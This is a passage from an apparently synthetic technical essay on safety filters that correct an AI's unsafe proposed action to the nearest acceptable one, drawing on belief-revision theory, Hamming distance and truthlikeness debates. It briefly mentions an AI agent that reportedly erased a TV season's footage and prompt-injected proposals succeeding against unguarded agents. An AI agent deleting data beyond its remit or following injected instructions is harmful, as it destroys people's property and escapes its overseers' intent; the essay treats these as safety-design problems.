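# Choosing the distance when an AI's unsafe proposal is corrected to the nearest acceptable action

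## What correcting to the nearest acceptable action means

An AI system that acts, whether by driving a robot's joints or by sending commands to other software, will sometimes propose an action that breaks a safety rule. A common safeguard is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. The program can block a bad action, or it can change the action just enough to satisfy the rules and let the changed version go ahead. The second method is called projection, or nearest-point correction. For example, the program might move a robot arm onto a slightly wider path when it is about to pass too close to a person, or reduce a payment that is over the limit to the limit.

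Changing a proposal just enough to make it acceptable requires a way to measure how far one action is from another. The measure seems obvious when actions differ only in a single quantity, such as an amount of money. But most actions differ in several ways at once, and different measures can then lead to different corrections under the same rules. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which parts of a proposal are kept.

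Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the method is widely used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Robotics engineers usually speak of safety filters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes these as checking each proposed command and modifying or replacing the unsafe ones. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained such a filter for a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. When the robot had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, it had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter.

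*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar correction for software agents. It checks an agent's tool calls (structured commands such as "refund this order to this card") against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. When the policy forbids a call, a search can look for a nearby call that the policy permits and that keeps the user's intent. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the search can cut the 70 to 40. The researchers replayed 252 denials that stemmed from the values in a call, and the search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of them. Of those edits, 64 sent a refund back to the order's original payment method. The search ran only after the episodes were over, so no agent in the experiments received a repaired call.

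### The set-up

Call the AI system the proposer and its action the proposal, *a*. The acceptable set, *S*, contains every action that satisfies the rules in force. A distance, *d*, gives a number *d(a, s)* for how far the action *s* is from *a*. The corrector is the program that replaces an unacceptable proposal, and the overseer is the person or body whose values the replacement should serve. Nearest-point correction is then

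C(a) = arg min *d(a, s)*, over all *s* in *S*,

where "arg min" means the action at which the distance is smallest. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give essentially this definition and leave *d* open, as "an arbitrary distance function". Markgraf and colleagues fill the gap with half the squared Euclidean distance, that is, ordinary straight-line distance, squared and halved.

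The formula doesn't always give exactly one answer. *S* may be empty, as when a robot is pushed so hard that it has no safe move. For that case, Zhang and colleagues train their filter to approach the action with the least predicted harm. A nearest action may also not exist even when *S* isn't empty. If the rule is "strictly less than 40" and amounts are infinitely divisible, every acceptable amount has a larger acceptable one that is closer to the unsafe proposal. Several members of *S* may also tie. Markgraf and colleagues exclude ties by assuming that *S* is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two acceptable actions stays inside *S*. That is a fair assumption for many motor commands, but not for a plan made of separate yes-or-no steps, which has no halfway points. Many unsafe proposals can also share one nearest point. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and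 it matters when the proposer is still learning.

Before a correction can be made, someone has to choose how to describe actions, what *S* contains, and which distance *d* to use. In the budget case, the description is an amount, *S* is every amount up to 40, and *d* is the gap between two amounts. These choices affect one another. For example, if the description also includes a date, paying the full 70 next month becomes a candidate. *S* also tends to leave out some safe actions because, as Krasowski and colleagues explain, a checker with hard guarantees admits only what it can verify. This report is about the choice of distance.

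Some other safeguards look similar. Refusal blocks the proposal without replacing it, though the proposer may get another try. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), for example, a language model that receives a warning about its tool call must either refuse or revise the call. A fixed fallback, such as an emergency stop, depends on the situation, regardless of the proposed action. Another safeguard removes unsafe options before the proposer chooses, so it picks among the rest. *MENTOR* (2026) does this by changing the probabilities with which a language model selects each next piece of a tool call.

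### An agent that wants to delete records

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a company's old customer records without backing them up or telling their owner. Agents do make mistakes like this. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a report that an agent erased the whole final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

Three yes-or-no features describe the plan: whether the agent deletes (D), backs up (B) and notifies (N). The proposal is D=1, B=0, N=0. The rule requires a backup or a notification for any deletion. The proposal is the only one of the eight possible plans that breaks this rule, so *S* has seven members. The simplest distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two plans differ.

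| Plan | D | B | N | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Back up and delete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Notify and delete | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Back up, notify and delete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Back up, keep the records | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Notify, keep the records | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Back up, notify, keep the records | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cancelling the deletion, backing up the records first and notifying their owner are each one change away from the proposed action, but their consequences are very different. Cancelling keeps the records and leaves the job undone. A backup lets the job go ahead and makes it reversible, but if the job was meant to erase personal data, the surviving copy defeats that purpose. If the only change is to notify the owner, the records are still permanently lost, but the owner knows about it.

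A real corrector has to pick one of the tied plans. If it checks them from 000 up to 111 and keeps the first minimum it finds, it cancels, whereas checking from 111 down to 000 makes it back up. The order of a loop, which the programmer may never have considered, therefore determines whether the company still has its records in place. A different list of features could break the tie, as could a distance that weights some features more than others.

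### Which properties a distance needs

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative and has three other properties. It is zero only between a thing and itself. It is symmetric, so the distance from *x* to *y* equals the distance from *y* to *x*. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so going from *x* to *z* by way of *y* is never shorter than going directly. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that people's judgements of similarity fit this pattern. He thought a comparison of features was the better model for things like faces or countries.

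A correction rule needs much less than a metric. This is clearest in belief revision, the theory of how to change a body of beliefs to fit new information. In *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, 1999), the reviser moves to the situations that fit the new information and are closest to those previously thought possible. This only requires that any two distances can be compared, and the distances need not be numbers. The definition works for sets of any objects, so it also applies to actions, with a single proposal in place of the old beliefs.

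Ties carry over less well from beliefs to actions. When several situations are equally close, Lehmann and colleagues keep them all. This is harmless for beliefs, because someone can believe that one of several situations holds without knowing which. But an agent can't carry out "cancel, back up or notify" without choosing among them.

A corrector doesn't need the triangle inequality, because it only compares *d(a, s)* with *d(a, t)* and never adds distances together. Squared Euclidean distance violates the inequality, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 on a line is 4, while those from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. It still gives the same corrections as Euclidean distance, because squaring doesn't change which point is nearest. Lehmann and colleagues add that one can make the inequality hold trivially by choosing all non-zero distances between 0.5 and 1, since any two of them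 then sum to at least 1.

Without the zero property, a corrector might alter proposals that broke no rule. If *a* is closer to itself than to any other action, an acceptable proposal is its own nearest point and passes through unchanged. A designer can get the same protection by testing each proposal first and correcting only those that fail, as the robot filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does.

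Whether the distance should be symmetric is harder to judge. Hamming distance treats adding a backup to a deletion and removing one from it as changes of equal size, but adding it uses some storage, while removing it may lose the records. Lehmann and colleagues note that when distance represents how difficult or unexpected a change is, the natural distance may well be asymmetric. I don't think removing a step should always count as a smaller change than adding one, even though nobody proposed the added step, because removing the backup is more dangerous than adding it. What the step does seems to matter more than whether the corrector adds or removes it.

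Whether the distance is symmetric doesn't matter for any one proposal, because the corrector only measures outward from *a*. Symmetry does limit which corrections are possible across proposals. Suppose that, under different rules on different occasions, the overseer wants plan X to become Y rather than Z, plan Y to become Z rather than X, and plan Z to become X rather than Y. An asymmetric distance can produce all three corrections. A symmetric one would need XY to be shorter than XZ, YZ shorter than XY, and XZ shorter than YZ, which is impossible. Few overseers will want such a cycle. A more common problem with symmetry is that a designer who uses a ready-made symmetric formula gives adding a backup the same weight as dropping one.

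A distance can be defined for any set of objects, including discrete actions. Lehmann and colleagues mention one that is 0 if two things are identical and 1 otherwise. Applied to the deletion proposal, it makes all seven acceptable plans tie. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it might not be possible to define a distance for discrete actions. Taken literally, this is too strong, but there may be no distance that anyone has a reason to use.

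### The case for changing little

The usual argument for the nearest action begins with a complaint about fallbacks. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis*, object that a replacement can differ so much from the original action that the agent never completes its task. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) makes a similar point about switching to the safest action available, which disregards the task entirely. Staying close is supposed to avoid this. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

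1. The proposal is good apart from the violation.
2. The rules capture what is wrong with it.
3. A change that is small by the chosen distance loses little of what was good.

If all three hold, the nearest acceptable action has lost the fault and kept most of the value.

In belief revision, the first premise has a natural defence because old beliefs presumably had some grounds, which is a reason to keep as many as the new information allows. An AI's proposal may have no such grounds, for example when it results from prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the agent's input. Sankar and colleagues also tested their agents against prompt injection, and 57.9% of direct attacks on unguarded agents succeeded. A proposal that comes from an attacker is bad as a whole, and a correction that keeps most of it may keep most of the attacker's plan.

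On the second premise, Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the written policy. They formalised only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and their proofs would not catch an error or omission in the formalisation. Minimal correction is more exposed to such errors than a cautious fallback, because it changes the proposal only as much as the rules require. Krasowski and colleagues point out that, for continuous actions, projection puts the corrected action on the boundary of the set that the checker has verified. Zhang and colleagues allow for a margin in their acceptance test, which helps when the rule is slightly wrong. A margin would not help with the deletion rule if the real objection is that the records can't be recovered, because a notice satisfies the rule without making them recoverable.

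The third premise is that the distance reflects what the overseer values. The deletion example casts doubt on this for Hamming distance, because its three corrections all have size one but very different losses. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of standard robot filters, which minimise the change to the action at each instant and so do not maximise reward over the whole task. Sankar and colleagues guard against the problem by separately specifying which edits preserve the user's intent. Cutting a payment from 70 to 40 counts as a repair only when the task allows a smaller amount, and for a bill of 70 it may be worth nothing. Their replayed denials weakly support the premise. The task succeeded in 16 of the 22 cases where the agent itself later made the call that the search had found, against 7 of the other 66. But the agents that found the fix unaided may have been more capable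 or had easier tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of how much supplying the repair would have helped.

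## Why every consistent correction rule ranks the alternatives

The deletion example ended with three corrections at the same distance from the proposal. A designer can't avoid choosing between them by adopting no distance and requiring only that the corrector behave consistently from one case to the next. A theorem from belief revision shows that any corrector that meets a short list of consistency conditions acts exactly as if someone had ranked all the alternatives beforehand.

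The conditions come from the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory originated partly in law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had been working on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences, before the three worked together. A legislature that wants its code to stop implying some provision can often repeal any one of several others, and logic doesn't determine which. Beliefs raise the same problem. Someone who thinks that all the swans on a lake are white, and that a certain bird there is a swan, must give up one of these beliefs on seeing that the bird is black. AGM leaves open which belief should go and only lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should satisfy.

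A person's beliefs can be represented as the set of possible worlds they leave open, where a possible world is a complete description of how things might be. New information is the set of worlds in which it is true, and revising beliefs means moving to some of those worlds. To apply the theory to actions, we replace worlds with actions, the old beliefs with the proposal *a*, and the new information with the acceptable set *S*. Because *S* will vary, we write *C(a, S)* for the set of actions that the corrector treats as equally good replacements for *a* when the acceptable set is *S*.

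### What the postulates ask of a corrector

*Success* requires the revised beliefs to include the new information. A corrector satisfies it if everything in *C(a, S)* belongs to *S*. For beliefs, this is the most controversial of the basic postulates, since a person may reasonably refuse to believe an implausible report. The postulate is easier to defend for actions, because a safety rule is an instruction, not a report that might be false. Policies do contain mistakes, however, so a later section discusses correctors that may reject their input.

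*Vacuity* covers the case where the new information doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, so the believer can just add it. For a single plan, this means if *a* is in *S*, then *C(a, S)* contains *a* and nothing else. That seems right as long as the rules cover what matters. But it stops a corrector from improving a permitted but careless plan, for example by adding a backup when the agent has already notified the records' owner. A designer who wants the backup can require it in the rules, and the corrector can then add it without violating Vacuity.

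*Consistency* requires the corrector to return an action whenever *S* isn't empty. Nearest-point correction fails this requirement when no nearest amount exists, as can happen when the rule is "strictly less than 40". A more practical worry is that every acceptable action may be bad, and the corrector must still pick one. Whether that is tolerable depends largely on whether *S* includes doing nothing. If it does, the ranking includes refusal as another alternative.

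*Extensionality* requires logically equivalent statements of a rule to lead to the same correction. Suppose a policy says that every deletion needs "a backup or a notification", and the corrector repairs a violation by adding whichever the policy mentions first. It will back up the records, but if an editor swaps the two nouns, it will notify the owner and delete the records without a backup. Extensionality forbids this dependence on word order. The policy's author may have mentioned backups first because they matter more, but that preference should then appear in the ranking, where somebody can check it.

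A harder case for Extensionality concerns the wording of the proposal. Say an agent proposes to notify the owner and delete the records, and a new rule forbids the deletion. If the notice is a yearly reminder that happens to go out on the same day, it should still go out. If its only purpose is to announce the deletion, it should not, because the announcement would be false. Yet both proposals are described as D=1, B=0, N=1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case with two believers. Abe and Bob agree that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob expects Smith to vote however the party does. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't. In AGM, each believer can have a different way of selecting what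 to keep. A corrector would need either different rankings for the two agents or a description of plans that includes what each step is for.

The last two postulates deal with a further rule, *T*, that tightens the original one. *Superexpansion* requires that an action among the best under *S* that also satisfies *T* be among the best when both rules apply, or *C(a, S)* ∩ *T* ⊆ *C(a, S ∩ T)*. For example, if the corrector changes the deletion proposal to "back up and delete", and the company then bans messages to owners at weekends, the corrector should still back up and delete rather than cancel the deletion, because the ban doesn't affect backups.

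*Subexpansion* keeps newcomers out. If at least one of the best actions under *S* satisfies *T*, then no action from outside that group may join the best: *C(a, S ∩ T)* ⊆ *C(a, S)* ∩ *T*. This asks for more than it appears to. Consider a designer who is unwilling to weigh a change in the deletion against a change in the backup. The designer calls one plan nearer than another only if it changes some of the same features and no others. Suppose the rules leave three plans:

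- back up and delete, which changes B
- cancel silently, which changes D
- cancel and notify the owner, which changes D and N.

Silent cancellation is nearer to the proposal than cancellation with a notice, and backing up can't be compared with either, so the best plans are backing up and cancelling silently. If a new rule bans silent cancellation, backing up and cancelling with a notice are left. Neither is nearer than the other, so both count as best. Cancelling with a notice has become one of the best plans, which breaks Subexpansion. The designer has done nothing foolish, because cancelling with a notice is now the smallest change that keeps the records where they are.

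Subexpansion in effect requires every pair of actions to be comparable, though they may tie. For a program that returns exactly one action, it follows from Superexpansion, because a chosen action that the new rule still allows must stay chosen, and the program can't return a second. AGM has two further basic postulates, Closure and Inclusion. Closure, which requires believers to accept the logical consequences of their beliefs, adds no constraint on a set of plans, and Inclusion already follows from Vacuity as stated here.

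### From the postulates to a ranking

In 1988 Adam Grove gave these postulates a geometrical form. He surrounded the old beliefs with nested sets of worlds, called spheres, where larger spheres represent greater departures from what the person believed. To revise, the person finds the smallest sphere that contains any world compatible with the new information, and moves to the compatible worlds inside it. Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, list what a system of spheres needs: the spheres nest, the innermost contains exactly the worlds compatible with the old beliefs, the outermost contains every world, and if any sphere contains a world where a given sentence is true, there is a smallest sphere that does. The last condition excludes cases like "strictly less than 40".

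For a corrector, the innermost sphere contains only the proposal. One possible system of spheres for the deletion plan puts "back up and delete" in the first ring around the proposal, "cancel" in the second, "notify and delete" in the third and everything else further out. Under the original rule, the corrector chooses "back up and delete". If the disk is full and a new rule bans backups, the nearest action in *S* is "cancel", so the corrector chooses that.

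Grove proved that a rule satisfies all the postulates exactly when it comes from a system of spheres. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon then restated the result in terms of rankings for finitely many yes-or-no features. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) gives their version as follows. A revision rule satisfies the postulates if and only if it always picks the minimal alternatives under some total preorder that puts those consistent with the old beliefs strictly first. A total preorder is a ranking that allows ties, in which any two items can be compared and, if *x* is at least as close as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as close as *z*.

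The proof for actions is short. Given a proposal *a*, we call *x* at least as close as *y* if the corrector would choose *x*, perhaps along with *y*, when they are the only acceptable actions. Success and Consistency require the corrector to choose at least one of them, so any two actions are comparable.

To see that the comparisons are transitive, suppose that *x* is at least as close as *y*, and *y* is at least as close as *z*. When the acceptable set is {*x*, *y*, *z*}, the corrector chooses something from it.

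1. If it chooses *z*, it also chooses *y*. Superexpansion and Subexpansion together make its choices from {*y*, *z*} exactly those of its choices from the larger set that remain, and *y* is one of its choices from the pair.
2. If it chooses *y*, it also chooses *x*, by the same reasoning about {*x*, *y*}.
3. So it chooses *x* in every case. By Superexpansion it still chooses *x* when *y* is no longer available, which makes *x* at least as close as *z*.

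A similar argument shows that the corrector picks exactly the highest-ranked (closest) actions in any finite acceptable set. Vacuity implies that *a* alone ranks highest.

The argument doesn't require the alternatives to be worlds or anyone to hold beliefs, so the theorem holds for actions as firmly as for beliefs. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) studies someone who must adjust a preference ranking to fit new preferences from an authoritative source, and again finds that a rule satisfying its postulates follows an underlying ranking.

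The proof assumes that every pair and every triple of actions could turn out to be the acceptable set. Suppose the rules can only leave {X, Y}, {Y, Z}, {Z, X} or a single action. A corrector that chooses X from the first pair, Y from the second and Z from the third breaks no postulate, but no ranking fits its choices. Falakh and colleagues show that such cycles arise in logics with limited means of expression, but never in a logic that can join any two sentences with "or". Most policy languages allow "or". Joining two of the pair rules with "or" makes all three actions acceptable, and whatever the corrector chooses from the three will conflict with one of its choices from the pairs.

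### Arrow's condition, and rules that break it

Economists had another form of this result by 1959, when Kenneth Arrow studied how people choose from menus. Under Arrow's condition, if you shorten a menu and some of your choices from the longer one remain, you should choose exactly those. This condition combines Superexpansion and Subexpansion. Arrow showed that a person whose choices cover all finite menus meets it exactly when those choices are the best items in some ordering. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has students prove that AGM revision satisfies Arrow's condition, and *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) extends an earlier correspondence between belief revision and rational choice.

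A simple corrector can break the condition. Suppose the options, from most to least cautious, are "cancel", "back up and delete" and "notify and delete". To avoid extremes, the corrector takes the middle option when there are three, but it takes the more cautious one when there are only two. With all three available, it backs up and deletes. If a rule then bans notifications, it cancels, even though backing up and deleting is unchanged and still acceptable. No ranking can produce both choices, because the first puts "back up and delete" above "cancel" and the second puts it below.

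That does not necessarily make the corrector irrational. Amartya Sen defended a similar pattern in 1993 with the example of a polite guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but leaves the last one. The available options can affect what choosing one of them means. If notification became unavailable because the owner has left the company, that may well be a reason to cancel. But then the situation has changed along with the acceptable set, and the designer can use a different ranking for it. The consistency conditions apply when a new rule only removes options, without changing what is known about those that remain.

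Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, analyses a more principled exception, drawn from a theory in which people believe only what would stay probable on learning any new fact compatible with it. As a rule for choosing, it keeps the shortest list on which every option is worth more than all the rejected options combined. Suppose backing up scores 4, notifying 3 and cancelling 2. Backing up can't stand alone, since 4 is less than 3 + 2, so the list is "back up" and "notify". If cancelling becomes unavailable, backing up can stand alone, since 4 is more than 3, and notifying drops off the list. Removing the worst option has eliminated the second-best, which violates Superexpansion, and Mierzewski notes that no plausibility ordering can represent rules of this kind. Such a rule might still be a sensible way to draw up a shortlist for a human. So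 "consistent" in the theorem means consistent in AGM's and Arrow's sense, which is not the only defensible one. But if a program must act on a single choice, it is hard to see what would justify dropping that choice when only the other available options have changed.

### The theorem doesn't say which ranking

A corrector can satisfy every postulate and still do very little to preserve the proposal. For example, a corrector could let acceptable plans through and cancel everything else whenever cancelling is allowed. It is consistent because it always ranks the proposal first, cancelling second and all other plans after that in any fixed order. Yet it is the kind of fixed fallback that minimal correction was meant to improve on. Another corrector could replace a bad proposal with the acceptable plan at the greatest Hamming distance. Given the deletion proposal, it would back up, notify and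 keep the records, changing all three features. It also satisfies all the postulates, because they require the proposal to rank first but allow the other plans to be ranked from farthest to nearest.

Hans Rott made this complaint about AGM itself in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, which argues that minimal change isn't central to the theory, though it quotes many authors who say it is. When new information contradicts the old beliefs, the postulates don't require the believer to keep any of them. They even allow "amnesic" revision, which leaves the believer with only the new sentence and its consequences. Rott answers the objection that the theorem reveals a hidden standard of closeness by arguing that the ranking may be only a technical device, which one could just as well read backwards. Rott sees the postulates that relate one revision to another as requirements of coherence rather than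 economy.

Another of Rott's arguments applies only partly to actions. Rott proves that if two different revisions both accommodate a sentence that contradicts the current beliefs, the set of beliefs that one changes never contains the set that the other changes. In AGM, beliefs include all their logical consequences, so a revision that keeps an extra old belief also adds an extra new one. Measured this way, every revision is minimal. This problem doesn't arise when plans are described by a short list of features. Backing up changes B, while backing up and notifying changes B and N, so the first is the smaller change. But the comparison depends on the list, and if one counts every statement that is true of a plan, including "it deletes or it notifies", Rott's result applies to plans as well.

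Strict minimisation is also criticised within belief revision. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, remarks that a believer who gave up a belief while "uncompromisingly" minimising the loss of information would behave implausibly. People who revised their beliefs this way would end up with an opinion on every question, including ones they had never considered. AGM avoids this by selecting several of the best candidates and keeping only what they have in common. The fault matters less for actions, since a plan has to specify every feature before anyone can carry it out. But a corrector can't use AGM's remedy, since it has to choose one of the tied plans.

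An intuitive sense of similarity could supply the ranking that consistency doesn't, but it may rank the alternatives wrongly. In 1973 David Lewis used similarity to explain counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. He proposed that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which its condition holds. Grove's spheres follow this model. In 1975 Kit Fine objected with an example: if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. That seems true, but a world where Nixon presses the button and a faulty wire stops the signal looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does, so judging by similarity would make the statement false.

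Lewis replied in 1979 that the relevant similarity isn't the kind people judge at a glance, and he ranked several kinds. Avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature matters most, followed by maximizing the region of space and time that exactly matches ours, and then avoiding small, local breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The ruined world is closer on this ranking, because the faulty wire requires an extra small breach and achieves only approximate resemblance, since Nixon's memory and the fingerprint on the button remain.

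Lewis reached this ranking by working backwards from the counterfactuals that people accept. An overseer can similarly check the corrections that a proposed ranking gives in test cases and adjust the ranking until they are acceptable. This works less well for actions, since a records officer and a privacy lawyer may disagree about whether to back up or cancel, whereas most people agree about Nixon and the button. The ranking then has to depend on someone's values or on a convention, such as the order in which a program happens to check the plans. Using a fixed checking order to break ties in Hamming distance is enough to make a corrector consistent. Counting changed features, which Mukesh Dalal proposed for belief revision in 1988, is another such convention, and the next section examines it.

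### What a distance adds to separate rankings

The theorem gives each proposal its own separate ranking, whereas a distance connects the rankings because one function has to produce them all. Lehmann and colleagues show that this adds no restriction if the distance may be asymmetric and every proposal is a single precise plan, because one can define *d(a, s)* as the position of *s* in the ranking for *a*. Requiring symmetry rules out cycles like the one in the previous section. They prove that a rule comes from a symmetric distance, with zero only between identical things, exactly when it satisfies Success, Vacuity and a condition that excludes such cycles of any length.

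Corrections do not fully determine the distance. An auditor who watches a corrector can learn that *s* is nearer to *a* than *t* is, but may be unable to learn whether *x* is nearer to *y* than *a* is to *b*. Lehmann and colleagues construct two arrangements of points that differ in this second kind of comparison and yield identical revisions. Two designers can therefore disagree about which distance is right even when both distances produce the same corrections.

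A proper distance also doesn't guarantee that correcting in stages gives the same result as correcting once. Suppose the AI proposes setting a dial to 0. One safety filter allows only −1.5, 1 and 2, and a stricter one allows only −1.5 and 2. Applied alone, the stricter filter moves the dial to −1.5. But if the looser filter is applied first, it moves the dial to 1, and the stricter filter then moves it to 2, the nearest setting it allows. A team that chains several filters should therefore measure from the original proposal, or accept that the order of the filters affects the outcome.

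A distance also rules out some corrections of proposals that are not fully specified. Lehmann and colleagues place *a* and *b* at equal distances above and below a line, with *c* and *d* on the line and *c* nearer to both. A person who believes *a* moves to *c*, and so does a person who believes *b*. No distance allows someone who is unsure between *a* and *b* to move to *d*, but AGM does, because it treats that state of mind as a third starting point with its own ranking.

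### When the proposal is vague

An agent might propose only to "clear out the old customer records", which could mean backing them up and then deleting them, or deleting them outright. The corrector then starts from a set of plans, which it can correct in two ways. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes them by purpose. *Revision* is for new information about a world that hasn't changed, and *update* is for bringing beliefs up to date when the world has changed.

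An example shows their difference. You know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on the table, you conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells you that a person has just *put* a book on the table, you shouldn't conclude this, since the magazine may already have been there. In the first case you use the news to work out which possibility was true. In the second you take each possibility in turn and work out how the change would have altered it.

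*A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) defines revision as selecting the acceptable alternatives closest to the original set as a whole, and update as finding the closest acceptable alternatives to each member of the set separately and then pooling them. Boutilier, in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, illustrates the pooling with an employee, Fred, who earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance. Fred's salary is then reported to be $50,000. A raise of that size most likely comes without a promotion in Purchasing and with one in Finance. The updated beliefs therefore leave both departments open, and include a promotion if Fred works in Finance. Boutilier derives the rankings from how plausible various events are in each department, arguing that this is easier to specify than a direct ranking of worlds. A designer might similarly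 find it easier to rank edits, such as adding a backup, than whole plans.

With the same ranking, revision and update agree on a single precise plan because there is only one reading to correct. They differ when the agent proposes to "clear out the old records", which could mean deleting them outright or backing them up first. Suppose only the second reading is acceptable, and the corrector ranks cancelling as the nearest acceptable alternative to outright deletion. Under revision, the corrector settles on backing up and then deleting, because that reading is already acceptable. Under update, it keeps that reading but changes outright deletion to cancelling, which leaves two possible actions.

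Whether revision or update is better depends on why the proposal is vague. If the agent meant that either plan would do, revision is right, because the agent has offered an acceptable plan. But if the proposal is vague because the corrector doesn't know which plan the agent has in mind, revision amounts to inferring that the agent meant the safe one because the other is forbidden. That inference is fair only if the agent knows the rules and tends to follow them. Update avoids the inference, but nobody can carry out its result as it stands.

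According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, revision requires rankings that compare every pair of alternatives, whereas update also allows partial ones. Update therefore suits the designer who would not weigh a change in the deletion against a change in the backup, although it will more often return several plans. *Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2014) reports that critics reject several of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update but keep the one that requires pooling. Pooling is useful for a vague proposal because it exposes the ambiguity. If every reading leads to the same correction, the corrector can go ahead without knowing what the agent meant. If the readings lead to different corrections, as with "back up and delete" and "cancel", someone has to find out which plan the agent intended or choose between the corrections on other grounds.

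## Counting changes, and why the count depends on the description

Counting changed features lets a corrector rank the alternatives to any proposal without the designer having to ask anyone what matters. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, proposed this method for programs that store facts and then receive information that contradicts them. Researchers still use it, for example to model machine learning as a series of belief changes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025). But the number of changes between two plans depends on the list of features that describes them, and many lists can describe the same plans.

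### Widening one feature at a time

Dalal's method starts with the set of situations that the old beliefs allow. If any of them fit the new information, it keeps those and stops. Otherwise, it adds every situation that differs from a member of the set in one feature, and checks again. The number of times it widens the set, *k*, is the smallest Hamming distance between a situation the old beliefs allow and one that fits the new information.

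Suppose the program believes that *a* and *b* are both true, and then receives the information that they are not both true. The only starting situation is (1, 1), which contradicts the new information. One widening adds (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both fit. The situation (0, 0) also fits, but it is two changes away, so the program now believes that exactly one of *a* and *b* is true. Dalal notes that several earlier methods would keep only "not both" here and lose everything from the old beliefs.

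For the deletion proposal, one widening reaches the three plans that tied in the first section: cancel, back up and delete, or notify and delete. None of them includes both a backup and a notification, so minimal change has turned the rule's "a backup or a notification" into "exactly one". Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compare ten methods of updating beliefs and argue that "or" should not be narrowed in this way. They seem right about beliefs, because learning that at least one of two things is true is not evidence against both being true. The objection is weaker for actions, since doing one of two sufficient things is usually enough, and an overseer who wants both can write "and" in the rule.

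### Is an equal count neutral?

Dalal counts every change equally to avoid being "biased in favor of any single atom", where an atom is a basic yes-or-no feature. Dalal also suggests testing for fairness by checking that the result does not depend on what the features are called. Counting passes this test. If a programmer swaps the names of the backup and notification features, the corrector still chooses the same plans.

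But a programmer can also split one feature into several. Suppose the customer records are stored in three tables, for contact details, orders and messages, and the programmer lists the deletion of each table as a separate feature. Cancelling now takes three changes, while backing up or notifying still takes one. Cancelling is no longer among the nearest corrections, although the agent is proposing to delete the same records under the same rule. Cancelling takes three changes even if the software can only delete all three tables together, so the cause isn't the new plans that the longer list makes possible, such as deleting only two tables.

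Splitting a feature into three parts that change together has the same effect as giving it three times the weight. A programmer could equally well split the backup into "export" and "upload", and the notification into "write" and "send". If the deletion remained a single feature, cancelling would then be the only nearest correction. Counting all changes equally therefore still gives some features more weight than others, depending on how the programmer divided them, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. Dalal planned to extend the method so that some beliefs would be easier to give up than others.

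### Miller's argument about the weather

The count can change even when the number of features stays the same, so forbidding programmers to split features would not solve the problem. The philosopher David Miller showed this in a debate about truthlikeness, or how close a false theory is to the truth. Karl Popper had defined truthlikeness to explain how science can progress from one false theory to a better one. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that under Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Tichý suggested counting the basic features that a theory gets wrong, and Miller objected that this count depends on the language in which the theory is stated.

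The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) presents the argument with three features of the weather. Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. We define the weather as "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and as "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still.

| Theory | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
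| The truth | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| A: cold, rainy, windy | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
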